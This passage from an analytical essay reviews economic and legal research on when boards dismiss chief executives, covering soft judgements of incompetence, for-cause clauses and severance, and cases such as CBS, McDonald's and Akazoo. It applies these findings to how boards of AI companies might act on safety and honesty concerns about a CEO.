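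A chief executive whom directors called incompetent was 30.6 percentage points more likely to lose the job in the following year. The average risk was 6.8%. A drop of one point on the budget scale raised the risk by 8.5 percentage points, so a firm would have to slip by three or four points for its results to matter as much as the directors' opinion. That opinion also predicted dismissal at firms that were meeting or beating their budgets.

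Boards did not fire people for bad luck or for decisions that had seemed reasonable at the time. In those cases, they tended to hire more managers to help. Directors called 132 chief executives incompetent at some point.

| What happened to the 132 | Number |
|---|---|
| The firm fired them | 84 |
| They led the firm into bankruptcy | 16 |
| They stayed because the board had no legal power to fire them | 18 |
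| They stayed because the fund manager could not win enough votes on the board | 6 |
| They stayed, and the board hired other managers to support them | 8 |

### When boards no longer had to persuade shareholders

Under the company law these countries inherited from communism, only a shareholders' meeting could dismiss a chief executive. Thirteen of the countries changed the law to let the board do it without a shareholder vote. They did so in different years, which created a natural experiment, because at any given time the change had reached some firms and not others. In the five years before the change, an average of 3.2% of firms dismissed their chief executive each year. The rate jumped to 13.3% in the year the law took effect, then settled at about 9%.

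Before the laws changed, a judgement of incompetence raised the risk of dismissal by 22.5 percentage points. Afterwards, it raised the risk by 48.7 points, while the effect of missing the budget changed by less than one point. Directors could show shareholders a missed budget under either system, but they could not easily pass on an impression they had formed by working with someone. At one Polish firm, before the law changed, the fund manager asked a shareholders' meeting to dismiss the management, and the other shareholders refused.

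The increase appeared only where the fund held a minority of the shares. A fund with a majority could win the vote by itself, so it had never needed to convince anyone.

This is close to a test of the rule that a board must be able to prove its case to outsiders. The old law required only a majority of shareholders, not proof. Even so, soft information affected dismissals less than half as much under that law as it did after the change, when directors had to convince only one another. Cornelli and colleagues warn that a board without the power to act on what it observes may keep an incompetent chief executive for too long.

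Directors called chief executives incompetent about as often before the laws (6.5% of the time) as after them (6.6%). They were therefore probably not inventing complaints to justify dismissals, because many of them had no dismissal to justify before the laws. There is also no sign in these rates that directors stopped forming judgements when they could not act on them, as Aghion and Tirole's model might suggest, although Cornelli and colleagues regard their findings as consistent with that model.

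### Whether the dismissals helped

A simple way to check directors' judgement is to compare firms that fired their chief executive with firms that did not. Cornelli and colleagues measured success mainly by whether the fund sold the firm or listed it on a stock market within about two years, which happened 41.1% of the time. Firms that had fired their chief executive were 3.8 percentage points less likely to succeed, though this difference could be due to chance. This comparison suggests that firing is useless or slightly harmful.

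But boards fire chief executives when a firm is in trouble, and firms in trouble do worse anyway. Suppose a troubled firm has a 20% chance of a sale if it keeps its chief executive and a 35% chance if it finds a new one, while a healthy firm has a 45% chance. If all the troubled firms fire their chief executives and all the healthy firms keep theirs, the comparison is between 35% and 45%. Dismissal then appears to lower the chance of a sale by 10 percentage points, although it raised the troubled firms' chance by 15.

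The new laws helped to solve this problem because they made dismissals more likely regardless of how well a firm was doing. If the laws affected firms only by making dismissals easier, any improvement they caused must have come from the dismissals. By this method, firing the chief executive nearly doubled the chance of a sale or listing and raised the next year's score against budget by 1.6 points, enough to take a firm from below its targets to above them. Keeping a chief executive whom the directors thought incompetent reduced the chance of a sale or listing from 41% to about 25%, though that estimate is less certain.

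The firms might have improved for other reasons, such as the laws frightening chief executives into working harder or other reforms arriving at the same time, but Cornelli and colleagues found few signs of this. Results improved when a law took effect, not when newspapers first reported that it was coming, which is when a worried chief executive would have started working harder. They improved only where the fund held a minority stake. In five other countries, a weaker law let shareholders vote to give the board this power. None of the firms studied there held such a vote, and their results did not change.

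The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its estimated size. One version of the calculation implies that a dismissal raised the chance of a sale by 133 percentage points, which is impossible. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that this method can give unrealistic figures, and they use a different one for their main estimates.

*Monitoring Managers* also cannot show how often the directors were right. With the earlier figures for removal (80 units of good if the concern is sound, 50 of harm if not), dismissals help on average as long as more than 38% of the concerns are sound. Directors who were right 60% of the time would gain an average of 28 units per dismissal, and those who were right 90% of the time would gain 67. In the data, both groups would appear as boards whose dismissals improved performance. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed an independent measure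 of which CEOs were incompetent, and nobody had one. Some of the dismissals that the laws made possible rested on missed budgets as well as on opinion.

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) points the same way. It covers 11,929 American start-ups backed by venture capital, about 15% of which had replaced at least one founder. In a simple comparison, firms that replaced a founder did worse. To estimate the effect of replacement itself, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' rules on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. Where courts enforce these agreements less strictly, investors can more easily hire an experienced replacement. On average, replacing a founder for this reason made a firm more likely to list on a stock market or sell at an attractive price.

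Replacement seemed to help more when the founder then left the firm. Ewens and Marx also write that it can go wrong if investors underestimate a founder's influence and loyal employees leave. OpenAI's directors made that mistake in 2023. But Ewens and Marx had no record of what the investors thought of each founder, so their results support replacement by informed investors in general and offer little evidence about hunches.

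### Boards that may punish bad luck

Evidence from public companies suggests that directors judge chief executives less accurately. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 and classed 875 of them as forced. They separated each company's performance into the part it shared with its industry and the part that was its own. A chief executive can do little about industry performance, so a board that judges well should ignore it. But when industry performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability of dismissal doubled.

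Jenter and Kanaan allow that some of these dismissals may not have been mistakes. A slump may call for different skills, or expose weaknesses that good times had hidden. In an industry with few companies, one chief executive's actions may also affect other companies' results. The slump made dismissal more likely mainly for chief executives who were already doing worse than their peers. This fits the idea that slumps expose weaknesses, but it also fits boards looking for someone to blame and choosing a weak performer.

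Other economists doubt that the pattern exists. In *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015) point out that researchers usually class a departure as forced if the press reported it that way, and otherwise rely largely on age, counting chief executives who leave before 60 as fired. Reporters may be more likely to call a departure a firing when results are bad, which would create the pattern even if boards judged fairly. When Fee and colleagues used other reasonable definitions and gave less weight to extreme stock returns, the effect of industry performance mostly disappeared. In *Luck and CEO Turnover*, they conclude that boards do not widely blame chief executives for bad luck. The effect of a company's own poor performance remained in every version of their tests.

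In *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover*, Raphael Flepp used a narrower test that does not depend on industries. He looked for outcome bias, the tendency to judge people by results that luck determined. A company whose shareholders gained 0.5% in a year is hardly better run than one whose shareholders lost 0.5%, and no chief executive can control the return that precisely. Flepp compared companies just above and just below zero, using about 28,000 company-years from 1993 to 2018. Chief executives with barely positive returns were about 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs, roughly half the risk of those with barely negative returns. A similar gap appeared between those who barely beat the S&P 500 share index and those who barely missed it.

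Flepp also has to decide which departures were dismissals, and observers may be more likely to call a departure a dismissal after a losing year. But his comparison makes it much harder to argue that the board had learned something real. Over time, boards paid more attention to returns relative to the market, which is a better measure, but they still read too much into tiny differences. They became less sensitive to whether the company had made or lost money and more sensitive to whether it had narrowly beaten the index.

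### Comparisons, personalities and excuses

*Interlocked Benchmarking* (Chen, Duchin and Fich, 2025), the most recent study, identifies one way in which directors go wrong. Chen, Duchin and Fich noticed that most independent directors of large American companies sit on several boards, and suspected that a director judges each chief executive against the others she knows. For example, a director might serve on the boards of a software company that returned 10% last year, an airline that returned 20% and a grocer that returned 15%. On this theory, she would judge the software company's chief executive the weakest of the three, even if the company had beaten all its rivals.

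Chen and colleagues tested whether directors judge a CEO against the other companies they serve, using data on 2,590 companies from 1997 to 2019. For each board, they calculated the share of independent directors for whom the company was the worst performer of all those they served. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in that share raised the annual probability that the CEO was forced out by 0.79 to 0.94 percentage points, or about a third of the average risk. After a director left the board for unrelated reasons, the performance of her other companies no longer affected that probability, which suggests that the effect came from the director's own comparison rather than a hidden link between the businesses.

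The results suggest that these comparisons did not teach directors anything useful. Where the company was the worst performer for at least half of the independent directors, profitability after a dismissal was weaker than at similar companies that kept their chief executives. The share price also fell by 3.4% around the announcement, compared with 1.0% where this was true for less than a quarter of the directors. The bias was stronger when the company was hard to assess and when directors held more outside seats. Both conditions are worrying for AI companies, whose safety performance is much harder to assess than their share price.

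Personality may also affect dismissals. *The Price of Prominence*, a *Journal of Management Studies* paper covering more than 4,000 chief executives, reports that extraverts may be more likely to be dismissed when performance declines.

Some apparent mistakes, however, may be sound judgements. *Blown Away by Hurricane Katrina*, a study of more than 2,500 American companies, suggests that boards use natural disasters as a public excuse for controversial dismissals. The directors may have lost confidence in the CEO long before the hurricane but lacked a reason that outsiders would accept. If so, the dismissal would look to an economist like punishment for bad luck, and the need for a public reason would have delayed some dismissals and led boards to give a false explanation for them.

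Outside pressure can also make a board's judgement worse. In *Governance and CEO Turnover* (2014), Fisman, Khurana and colleagues argue that shareholders blame chief executives for random swings in performance, and that directors who fear shareholders go along with them. Among large American companies from 1994 to 2007, those with stronger takeover defences, which also protect directors, seemed to make better decisions about dismissal. The chief executives they kept performed better. Those they fired had been performing better beforehand too, which suggests that these boards were not just reacting to bad numbers. Fisman and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and stress that such defences are bad for companies on average.

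OpenAI's nonprofit board was even better protected from shareholders in 2023, but employees and Microsoft pressed it to keep its chief executive.

### From competence to honesty and safety

The private-equity directors differed from most public-company directors in ways that probably improved their judgement. Each fund typically owned about a quarter of the firm, so its manager had good reason to learn what was going on and would lose money by firing the wrong person. Directors with less at stake and more boards to serve on have more reason to rely on the latest figure or the nearest comparison. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* likewise assumes that directors care about a chief executive's true ability because they own shares.

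A financial stake is less likely to make directors judge accurately when the concern is about safety. A fund manager who wants to sell a firm at a profit has a strong reason to judge the CEO's competence accurately. A director with shares in an AI company would have the same reason, but also a reason to dismiss a concern that might delay a profitable release. Independent directors without shares avoid that conflict, but they lack the incentive that seems to have made the private-equity directors attentive.

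The judgements in *Monitoring Managers* also concerned competence, whereas OpenAI's directors doubted Altman's honesty. Cornelli and colleagues found few complaints about misconduct or slackness: seven of shirking, twelve of running the firm too comfortably, seven of self-dealing and one of building an empire through acquisitions. Such complaints raised the risk of dismissal by 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the seven chief executives suspected of self-dealing, two were fired, three owned a majority of the shares and could not be fired, one bankrupted the firm, and one was eventually cleared. These numbers are far too small to show whether directors can tell an honest chief executive from a dishonest one.

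Directors also cannot count on experience to improve their judgement. In *Do boards learn to hire?*, Boivie, Gee and colleagues (2025) found that among large American companies from 1999 to 2020, boards with more experience of choosing chief executives chose slightly worse ones. They suspect "superstitious learning", in which people draw firm lessons from experience that does not support them, though they inferred this cause from the pattern of results. Such learning is most likely when decisions are rare, complex and different each time, and their results are hard to read. Most directors see only one or two changes of chief executive at a given company. The study covered hiring, and it cites other research in which boards with experience of firing became more responsive to poor performance. But *Performance-induced CEO turnover* finds that boards seem to learn slowly about a chief executive's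 ability.

Directors get even less feedback on their judgements about safety. The private-equity boards saw each year's sales and profits, and could tell within a couple of years whether a new chief executive was doing better. A director who believes that a chief executive would hide a dangerous test result may never find out whether she is right. If no accident follows, she may think that removing him prevented one or, if he stayed, her colleagues may think she was wrong. Neither conclusion is justified, because there would probably have been no accident whether he stayed or left.

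Directors should give more weight to a judgement of competence that they formed through frequent first-hand dealings, before the results came in, than to a general sense that someone is unsafe. The timing matters because an embarrassing incident may distort a director's memory of everything the chief executive said before it, a form of outcome bias.

No study has yet compared directors' private doubts about a chief executive's honesty on safety with what later proved true. There are too few leading AI companies to repeat the work of Cornelli and colleagues, but a single board could collect some evidence on how accurate its own directors' doubts are. Each time the chief executive makes a checkable statement, such as that the outside testers were satisfied, every director could privately note whether they doubt it before someone asks the testers.

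Suppose that forty such checks show ten statements to be misleading and thirty to be accurate. One director had doubted six of the misleading statements (60%) and six of the accurate ones (20%). Her doubt about a new statement of the same kind should therefore triple the odds that it is misleading, which would raise an initial estimate of 5% to about 14%. Another director had doubted half of the statements in each group, so that director's doubt about a new statement should not change the estimate.

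Ten misleading statements are too few to give a precise figure, and a chief executive who knows about the checks may be careful about small matters but still lie about a large one. The board would still have a rough measurement, whereas now it has to guess.

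## Do for-cause clauses stop boards from acting?

"Cause" in a chief executive's contract normally affects only severance pay, so a board can usually dismiss a chief executive over a concern that matches none of the grounds listed in the contract. Directors who don't realise this may feel bound by the list even when they trust their own judgement of the chief executive. In the rules for removing a director or a trustee, however, "cause" can determine whether anyone has the power to remove that person at all.

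### Money in one case, power in the other

In *2026 Study of CEO Employment Agreements*, Kalfen (2026) examined the contracts of 95 chief executives of large American companies in the S&P 500. He writes that such contracts leave employment at will and mainly set the financial terms and procedure for a separation. All 95 promise severance if the chief executive is dismissed without cause, but not if the dismissal is for cause. The cash part is typically one or two years' pay, and share awards often vest early. Only 21% of S&P 500 companies have such a contract, but many of the others promise severance through a company-wide plan.

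Delaware law gives the board firm control over who runs the company. In 2015 the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that would have let shareholders remove officers over the board's objection, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015).

Only shareholders can dismiss a director of a Delaware corporation, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* notes. A board can therefore fire a chief executive who remains a director and can still vote at its next meeting. A company can require shareholders to have cause for removing a director only if it has staggered terms or cumulative voting, according to Morris James (2016), a Delaware law firm. Cumulative voting lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate, so that a minority can elect someone. OpenAI's directors could remove Brockman from the board in 2023 because they governed a nonprofit,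 which had no shareholders.

A company can partly prepare for this by having its chief executive sign, on joining, a resignation from the board that takes effect if the job ends. The Delaware Code allows a director's resignation to depend on a future event, but it expressly allows such a resignation to be irrevocable only where the director fails to win enough votes for re-election. A chief executive might therefore be able to withdraw the resignation just before the board needed it.

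Trustees can be the hardest to remove. The Delaware Code allows the document that creates a trust to set terms for removing a trustee. Without such terms, a court has to do it, on grounds such as a breach of trust, unfitness, or hostility that threatens the trust's efficient administration. In 2016 Douglas du Pont, the beneficiary of five family trusts whose documents had no removal terms, asked the court to replace their trustee. He complained of a miscalculated payment, little contact with advisers and a refused request for money, and said that his family had lost confidence in the trustee. Slights (2017), in *Douglas W. du Pont v. Wilmington Trust Company*, took du Pont's factual allegations as true and still dismissed the case before trial. He found that one miscalculation did not suggest a general inability to do the job, and cited a treatise under which honest mistakes justify removal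 only if they are serious or frequent enough to suggest incompetence. Morris James reports that the petition failed on every ground, including hostility.

Du Pont's case was fairly weak, since he already directed the trusts' investments and had left the trustee with mostly clerical work. Even so, a court may not accept lost confidence as grounds for removing a trustee, so anyone who gives a trust power over an AI company, as Anthropic's founders did, should write down how to remove one who has lost the others' confidence.

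### What contracts count as cause

According to Kalfen, the usual grounds for dismissal for cause are failure to perform assigned duties, wilful misconduct, a felony conviction, dishonesty or fraud, acts of moral turpitude, failure to follow directions, breach of confidentiality and breach of the company's code of conduct. Incompetence is not on the list, and failure to perform duties, the closest ground, doesn't cover someone who performs them badly. In the study by Cornelli and colleagues, private-equity directors fired some chief executives for incompetence, and most of those executives would probably have collected severance under a contract with these grounds.

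Incompetence falls far short of cause, as the battery maker Exide learned. In late 2018 it dismissed its chief executive and told him that this was "obviously without cause". A few months later, while the two sides were finishing the paperwork, Exide reclassified the dismissal as for cause. It said he had been grossly negligent in handling the proposed sale of an idle factory to a Chinese buyer when the company badly needed cash. An arbitrator ruled for the chief executive, according to *Terminating a CEO for Cause* (2020), an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. Gross negligence in Delaware requires something like reckless indifference to the shareholders. The buyer had sent mixed messages, the board itself had been reluctant to sell to a competitor, and the late reclassification looked contrived.

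Dishonesty is usually a listed ground for cause, so distrust of a chief executive can amount to cause, but the board needs hard information to prove a lie. Two-thirds of the agreements Kalfen studied send disputes to binding arbitration, where an outsider decides whether the facts fit the definition of cause. About 73% let the chief executive correct the conduct if possible, though Kalfen thinks this right is of little use against most of the listed grounds. In 28%, the chief executive can address the board before it decides, and 7% require a supermajority vote to find cause.

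Another common contract term can make steps short of dismissal expensive. Many contracts let a chief executive resign for "good reason", which typically includes a reduction in authority or duties, and collect severance as if the board had dismissed them. A board that took release decisions away from its chief executive during a safety inquiry might therefore allow that person to resign with severance. Directors should check for this term before they limit an executive's authority.

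### How #MeToo widened the definition

Boards can add a ground for dismissal once they have learned to expect a particular harm. In October 2017, reporters revealed decades of sexual abuse allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, and the #MeToo movement followed. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that within a year, some companies were rewriting executives' contracts to name sexual harassment as cause for dismissal.

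Arnow-Richman, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon measured the change in *Anticipating Harassment* by coding every ground for dismissal in the contracts of S&P 1500 chief executives from 2015 to 2020. Traditional definitions of cause were short, exclusive lists, most of which did not cover sexual misconduct, so a board that dismissed a chief executive for it risked owing full severance. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of personnel, summarises the figures.

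| Term in the contract | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment or discrimination is cause | 4% | 12% |
| Breach of company policy is cause | 57% | 69% |
| Chief executive may cure the conduct | 71% | 67% |
| Finding cause takes a supermajority of the board | 27% | 18% |

Breach of company policy, the general ground for dismissal, was already far more common than the specific ground and rose by more percentage points. It is also more useful to a board that cannot foresee every harm, because directors can change a policy without renegotiating the contract. An AI company could put its rules on safety testing and reporting to the board into a policy that binds the chief executive. Breaching that policy would then count as cause for dismissal under an ordinary contract.

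The new clauses have limits. The CHRO Association warns that a contract may list misconduct as cause but define it so that the board must also show intent, seriousness or harm. Arnow-Richman and colleagues note that the contracts had changed, but that it was too early to know whether boards behaved differently.

Boards started to behave differently while harassment clauses were still rare. *CEO Succession Practices* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) links five of the 12 forced departures of S&P 500 chief executives in 2018 to #MeToo. In the previous five years, only one chief executive in the index had left over personal conduct. *Reputation, Exposure, and Exit* (Baharad, Eckstein and colleagues, 2026) found that after October 2017, resignations rose more at companies that had previously filed more notices of directors and executives leaving, which the study uses as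 a measure of exposure to scrutiny. Companies need not disclose why someone leaves, so the study cannot show how many of these departures involved misconduct. But no law of corporate governance had changed, and few contracts had. Boards seem to have held back before 2017 mostly because they tolerated the conduct, with the contract as a smaller obstacle or a convenient excuse.

### Dismissed chief executives usually get paid

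Boards often pay more severance than they owe, which they presumably wouldn't do if severance stopped them from acting. *Golden Handshakes*, David Yermack's study of 179 chief executives who left Fortune 500 companies, found that more than half received severance and that the average package was worth $5.4 million. Boards awarded most of the money without any contract requiring it. An earlier draft (Yermack 2004) covered 164 departures and apparently counted more kinds of payment. It found that 84% of dismissed chief executives received some payment, and it put their average package at $7.1 million.

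Goldman and Huang, in *Contractual Versus Actual Severance Pay Following CEO Turnover*, found that about 40% of departing S&P 500 chief executives got more severance than their contracts required. The extra averaged about $8 million, or nearly two and a half years' pay. When chief executives left voluntarily, large extra payments were associated with weak boards, which suggests favouritism. When boards forced them out, the extra payments went to those who had done shareholders the most damage, and were more likely at companies with heavy debts. Goldman and Huang conclude that these boards were paying for a quick and quiet exit by someone who could have made the succession long and bitter. Shareholders seem to accept this, since in Yermack's draft, share prices hardly moved on average when companies disclosed severance for a chief executive who had been fired, but fell by 1.9% when the chief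 executive had left voluntarily.

Severance raises the action threshold for removal, but often only slightly. If the company pays an amount S whether or not the concern is sound, removal is worthwhile when

p > (C + S) / (B + C)

The earlier figures for removal were 80 units of good if the concern is sound and 50 of harm if it is not. If each unit is worth $1 million, an $8 million payment raises the threshold from 38% to 45%. If each unit is worth $10 million, the same payment raises it only to 39%. The typical company in Kalfen's study had a market value of about $30 billion, and $8 million is less than 0.03% of that.

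Whether to claim cause is a separate decision from whether to dismiss. Claiming cause pays only if q × S is greater than L, where q is the probability that an arbitrator would agree that there was cause, S is the severance at stake, and L is the cost of the fight in fees and distraction. If S is $8 million and L is $3 million, q has to be above 37.5%. Directors who think it 60% likely that their chief executive misled them may have good grounds for removal. But if their evidence is mostly soft, they might have only a 20% chance of convincing an arbitrator, and claiming cause would lose $1.4 million on average. In that case, they should dismiss the chief executive without claiming cause and pay the severance.

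Directors may fear that shareholders will sue them for paying someone they could have fired for cause. Directors of the clothing company lululemon faced such a lawsuit after paying severance to its departing chief executive. In 2020 the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected the claim and held that the directors had acted reasonably, according to Proskauer.

### CBS, McDonald's and Akazoo

Les Moonves left as head of the broadcaster CBS in September 2018, after several women accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The company set aside $120 million in severance and postponed deciding whether it had cause until its lawyers finished an inquiry. In December the board decided that it had cause. Its grounds included breaches of company policy and of his contract, and a wilful failure to cooperate fully with the inquiry. BloombergQuint's *Moonves Pay Punishment Caps Year of CEO Naming and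 Shaming* covered the decision alongside other companies' responses to accusations that year. Moonves disputed the decision, but the money went back to the company in 2021.

In November 2019 the McDonald's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a consensual relationship with an employee, which broke company policy. The board treated the dismissal as without cause, and he left with a package worth tens of millions of dollars. Bloomberg Law observed that boards have to abide by their employment contracts and cannot cut an exit package just because it might look bad. In 2020 the company said it had found evidence of sexual relationships with three more employees, and it sued Easterbrook for concealing them. At the end of 2021 he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million.

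Neither CBS nor McDonald's had to establish cause before its chief executive left. CBS withheld the severance money and left open whether the termination was for cause, so it could decide later. McDonald's removed Easterbrook just as quickly on the evidence it had, but it agreed to his severance before it knew the facts and then needed two years to recover the money. Exide's mistake was to reclassify a termination without new evidence that persuaded the arbitrator.

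The third case comes closest to a hard-to-state concern, because the board had a strong suspicion it could not yet prove. In early 2020 a hedge fund questioned the accounts of Akazoo, a subscription streaming company, and a special committee of the board began to investigate. On 1 May, Akazoo announced that it had dismissed its chief executive for cause, citing conduct inconsistent with company policies, "including lack of cooperation with the investigation". It did not accuse him of fraud. Three weeks later it announced that former managers and their associates had defrauded investors for years.

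Proskauer's lawyers, who were not involved and worked from the public filings, think the order was deliberate. The contract listed wilful acts that materially injured the company, which would cover fraud, but on 1 May the board may not have had enough evidence that the chief executive was involved in it. The contract also listed wilful refusal to follow the board's directions, and the lawyers infer that the board relied on that ground, which it could already prove.

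When a chief executive refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, the directors see it firsthand and can document it, even if the suspicion behind the inquiry is still vague. The refusal is weaker as evidence of guilt, since an innocent chief executive may refuse on a lawyer's advice.

### A clause for concerns that are hard to state

Chief executives' contracts could do more to help boards act on safety concerns. A duty of candour could require the chief executive to tell the board promptly about events such as a failed safety test, a skipped review or a written objection from the head of safety. It could also require the chief executive to correct any wrong statement to the board within, say, five days of learning of the error. If a material breach of this duty counted as cause for dismissal, the directors would have to show that the chief executive knowingly withheld information, but not that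 the product was dangerous.

A clause requiring honesty should cover what a chief executive tells the people who run safety reviews, as well as what the board is told. Murati testified that Altman had misinformed her about whether a model needed a safety review. A duty owed only to the board would not have covered that statement, because he made it to an executive. If the clause applies only to "wilful" breaches, the board would also have to prove what the chief executive was thinking. One solution is to count repeated failures whatever the motive. The chief executive might lose half the severance for three uncorrected misstatements in a year, and all of it for one proven lie. Directors who see a pattern in small incidents could then cite it as cause, provided they had kept a record.

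An explicit duty to cooperate with inquiries would spare boards from having to treat non-cooperation as a refusal to follow directions, as Akazoo's board did. The duty could require the chief executive to answer investigators' questions, preserve messages and leave witnesses alone. An honest person can easily comply, but a skilful liar can also appear to, so the clause will catch panic and obstruction more often than deceit. It works best alongside a term that withholds severance until the inquiry ends, as CBS did, and a term stating that temporary limits on authority during an inquiry do not count as good reason to resign.

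No definition of cause will cover an engineer's unease, or directors' distrust that isn't based on any single false statement. In these cases, the contract can provide for a fair payment and a neutral announcement when the chief executive is removed without fault. The board then has no reason to exaggerate its case, and the chief executive has less reason to fight. Agreed severance may also make chief executives more candid while they are in office, as it did in Ferreira and Li's model. In another model, Inderst and Mueller (2005) found that the best contract includes severance when the aim is to get a chief executive to reveal that the company should change course, even if they lose their job as a result.

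Peggy Huang found that companies with severance agreements later performed worse than the market, especially if they paid only in cash, according to Tulane University's *Researcher says CEO severance provisions impair stock performance* (2011). She controlled for size, risk and governance, but chief executives may be more likely to insist on severance agreements at companies that expect trouble. Her results are still a reason to pay part of the severance in shares and to keep the total moderate.

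When a board dismisses a chief executive over a safety concern, the severance agreement should expressly let both sides tell regulators about dangerous models, since either may know something regulators need to hear. Yermack says one purpose of severance is to stop an angry former chief executive from reporting irregular practices to regulators. In Kalfen's study, 63% of the contracts forbid disparagement, usually permanently. US securities regulators already treat overly broad confidentiality terms as a possible obstacle to whistleblowers.

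### Abuse and recruitment

A board could go further and count "loss of the board's confidence" as cause. A faction could then dismiss a chief executive it disliked without paying severance. In *Of Power and Process* (2018), written when companies were quickly dismissing accused harassers, Arnow-Richman points out that there were doubts about whether some of those dismissals were justified, and argues for attention to fairness towards the accused. Chief executives have better contracts than most employees, but a clause this broad would remove most of the protection those contracts give.

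A for-cause clause that allowed dismissal on an impression would gain the board very little. Directors can already dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust, so the clause would save only the severance. A chief executive who could lose both the job and the money on an impression would also have more to fear from admitting a problem. Grounds based on conduct, such as withholding a test result or refusing to answer investigators, are harder to abuse. A hearing, a right to bring a lawyer and a decision by directors who did not make the accusation would add protection, though they would delay the decision by a few days.

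It is harder to say whether stricter terms drive away good candidates. Smaller companies offer these contracts more often, which Kalfen attributes to their need to attract talent, so candidates evidently value the protection. But 69% of contracts listed breach of policy as cause, and people still signed them, though perhaps for higher pay. A duty of candour may also put off the candidates a safety-minded board would least want, but none of these studies measured that effect.

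Timing is a bigger practical obstacle. Nearly all the contracts Kalfen studied require the chief executive's written consent to any change, and about a third have no end date. A board that already distrusts its chief executive would have to ask that person to accept a duty of candour, which would reveal its suspicion. Directors can avoid this by including such terms when they hire a chief executive or renew a contract, while relations are still good.

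## What acting wrongly costs, and what failing to act costs

Nobody has measured how often boards ignore sound safety concerns, or how often they act on unfounded ones. The closest question economists have studied with data is whether boards dismiss too few chief executives. They measure the cost in profits and share prices, so their results apply only loosely to safety.

### Whether boards are too slow

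Between 1970 and 2006, large American companies dismissed about 2% of their chief executives a year. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) examines whether that was too few. It models a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and weighs the gain from a replacement against the cost of a dismissal. In the model, a dismissal would have to cost at least $200 million for the board to act as rarely as real ones do.

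Most of that was not a real cost to the company. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's online journal, Taylor said that boards behave as if a dismissal cost about $1.3 billion, when severance, search fees and disruption come to about $300 million. He calls the rest entrenchment, meaning personal burdens on directors that shareholders don't share, such as the stress of the process or the loss of a friend. The two totals differ too much for either to be a useful dollar figure, but both accounts attribute most of the cost to entrenchment.

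In Taylor's model, boards would dismiss about 13% of chief executives a year without entrenchment. Shareholder value would rise by 3%, but profitability by only 0.5%. The gains are limited because bad chief executives would still do damage before the board recognised them, companies would pay for more changes of leader, and the extra dismissals would fall on people who were "bad but not horrible". Boards therefore seem to dismiss far too few chief executives, but to lose only a modest amount of money as a result.

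There are reasons to doubt even that. Taylor attributes whatever the real costs don't explain to entrenchment, and he can observe those costs only at companies that went ahead with a dismissal. Boards may have avoided the most damaging dismissals, such as those that would have set off a staff revolt. Taylor notes that shareholders may also accept some entrenchment because it helps to attract a talented chief executive. He found almost no entrenchment at the larger half of S&P 500 companies, perhaps because their directors care more about their public reputation. Boards have also become quicker to dismiss chief executives. Bloxham (2011), in *Should more CEOs be fired?*, reports from the same research that the dismissal rate was nearly 4% a year between 2000 and 2006.

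More recent data still suggest that boards dismiss too few chief executives. Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, studied 3,627 North American companies up to 2019 and found a dismissal rate of about 3%, which he also considers far too low. More independent boards were only slightly more willing to dismiss. He estimates that about 40% of a board's initial uncertainty about a chief executive's quality remains after fifteen years, because so much of a company's performance is noise. The average chief executive in his data lasted about eight years, so a chief executive will usually leave before the company's results settle the board's doubts.

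Some of the apparent slowness comes from the usual way of counting dismissals, which tends to class anyone over 60 as retiring. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen avoid this problem by assuming that chief executives who leave when results are excellent would have left anyway, and attributing any higher rate of departure at worse-performing companies to poor performance. Each year, 6.8% of chief executives at the best-performing companies left in ways that the usual method calls voluntary, compared with 13.7% at the worst. They conclude that poor performance causes between 38% and 55% of all departures, about twice the share that earlier studies had classed as forced.

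On this evidence, boards respond to failure more often than Taylor's 2% suggests, but quietly. The annual rate of departures due to performance is between 4.4% and 6.4%, still well below 13%. That rate also includes chief executives who quit without any pressure from the board, so it probably overstates how active boards are. Counts of openly forced exits are still lower. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* estimates that companies forced out about three in ten of the chief executives who left between 2017 and 2025.

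Jenter and Lewellen also looked at 412 chief executives whose companies had been involved in misconduct, such as false accounts or backdated share options. Afterwards, the yearly chance of a departure due to performance rose from about 6% to 16%. But misconduct had no detectable effect on chief executives whose companies were performing extremely well, and Jenter and Lewellen infer that boards will forgive it if performance is good enough. If boards forgive misconduct that regulators have documented, the board of an AI company with fast-growing revenue is unlikely to dismiss its chief executive over a concern that nobody can prove.

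### What directors risk by acting

Directors who force out a chief executive also put their own board positions at risk. Von Meyerinck and colleagues found that these directors lose votes at the other companies they serve. Withheld votes rose by nearly 20%, about two and a half times the rise after an earnings restatement and half the rise after a bankruptcy. The directors were also more likely to stop serving on boards altogether. Those who stayed lost some seats, mostly at the company that dismissed the chief executive, and the seats they later gained were at smaller and less prestigious companies.

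Shareholders did not punish every dismissal. von Meyerinck and colleagues found the penalty in these cases:

- The dismissal followed a serious decline in performance.
- The chief executive had been in office for between three and thirteen years, when a mismatch should already have been obvious.
- The director had joined the board under that chief executive, or sat on the committee responsible for pay or nominations.

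The penalty was also about twice as large when the board had no permanent successor ready. Directors who dismissed a chief executive in the first three years, or before performance had collapsed, did not lose a detectable number of votes. Shareholders seem to object to boards that act late or unprepared, so fear of their reaction is a poor reason to put off a dismissal. The evidence on early action is limited, however. Only about 25 of the 206 dismissals came before a collapse in performance, and the study did not separate cases where the board gave a reason shareholders could not check.

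Once a director has missed the best time to act, her own re-election is safer if she keeps waiting and hopes that the company recovers. Von Meyerinck and colleagues also compared companies that were equally likely to dismiss their chief executive, judging by their results and other characteristics. Directors who dismissed the chief executive lost more votes than those who did not.

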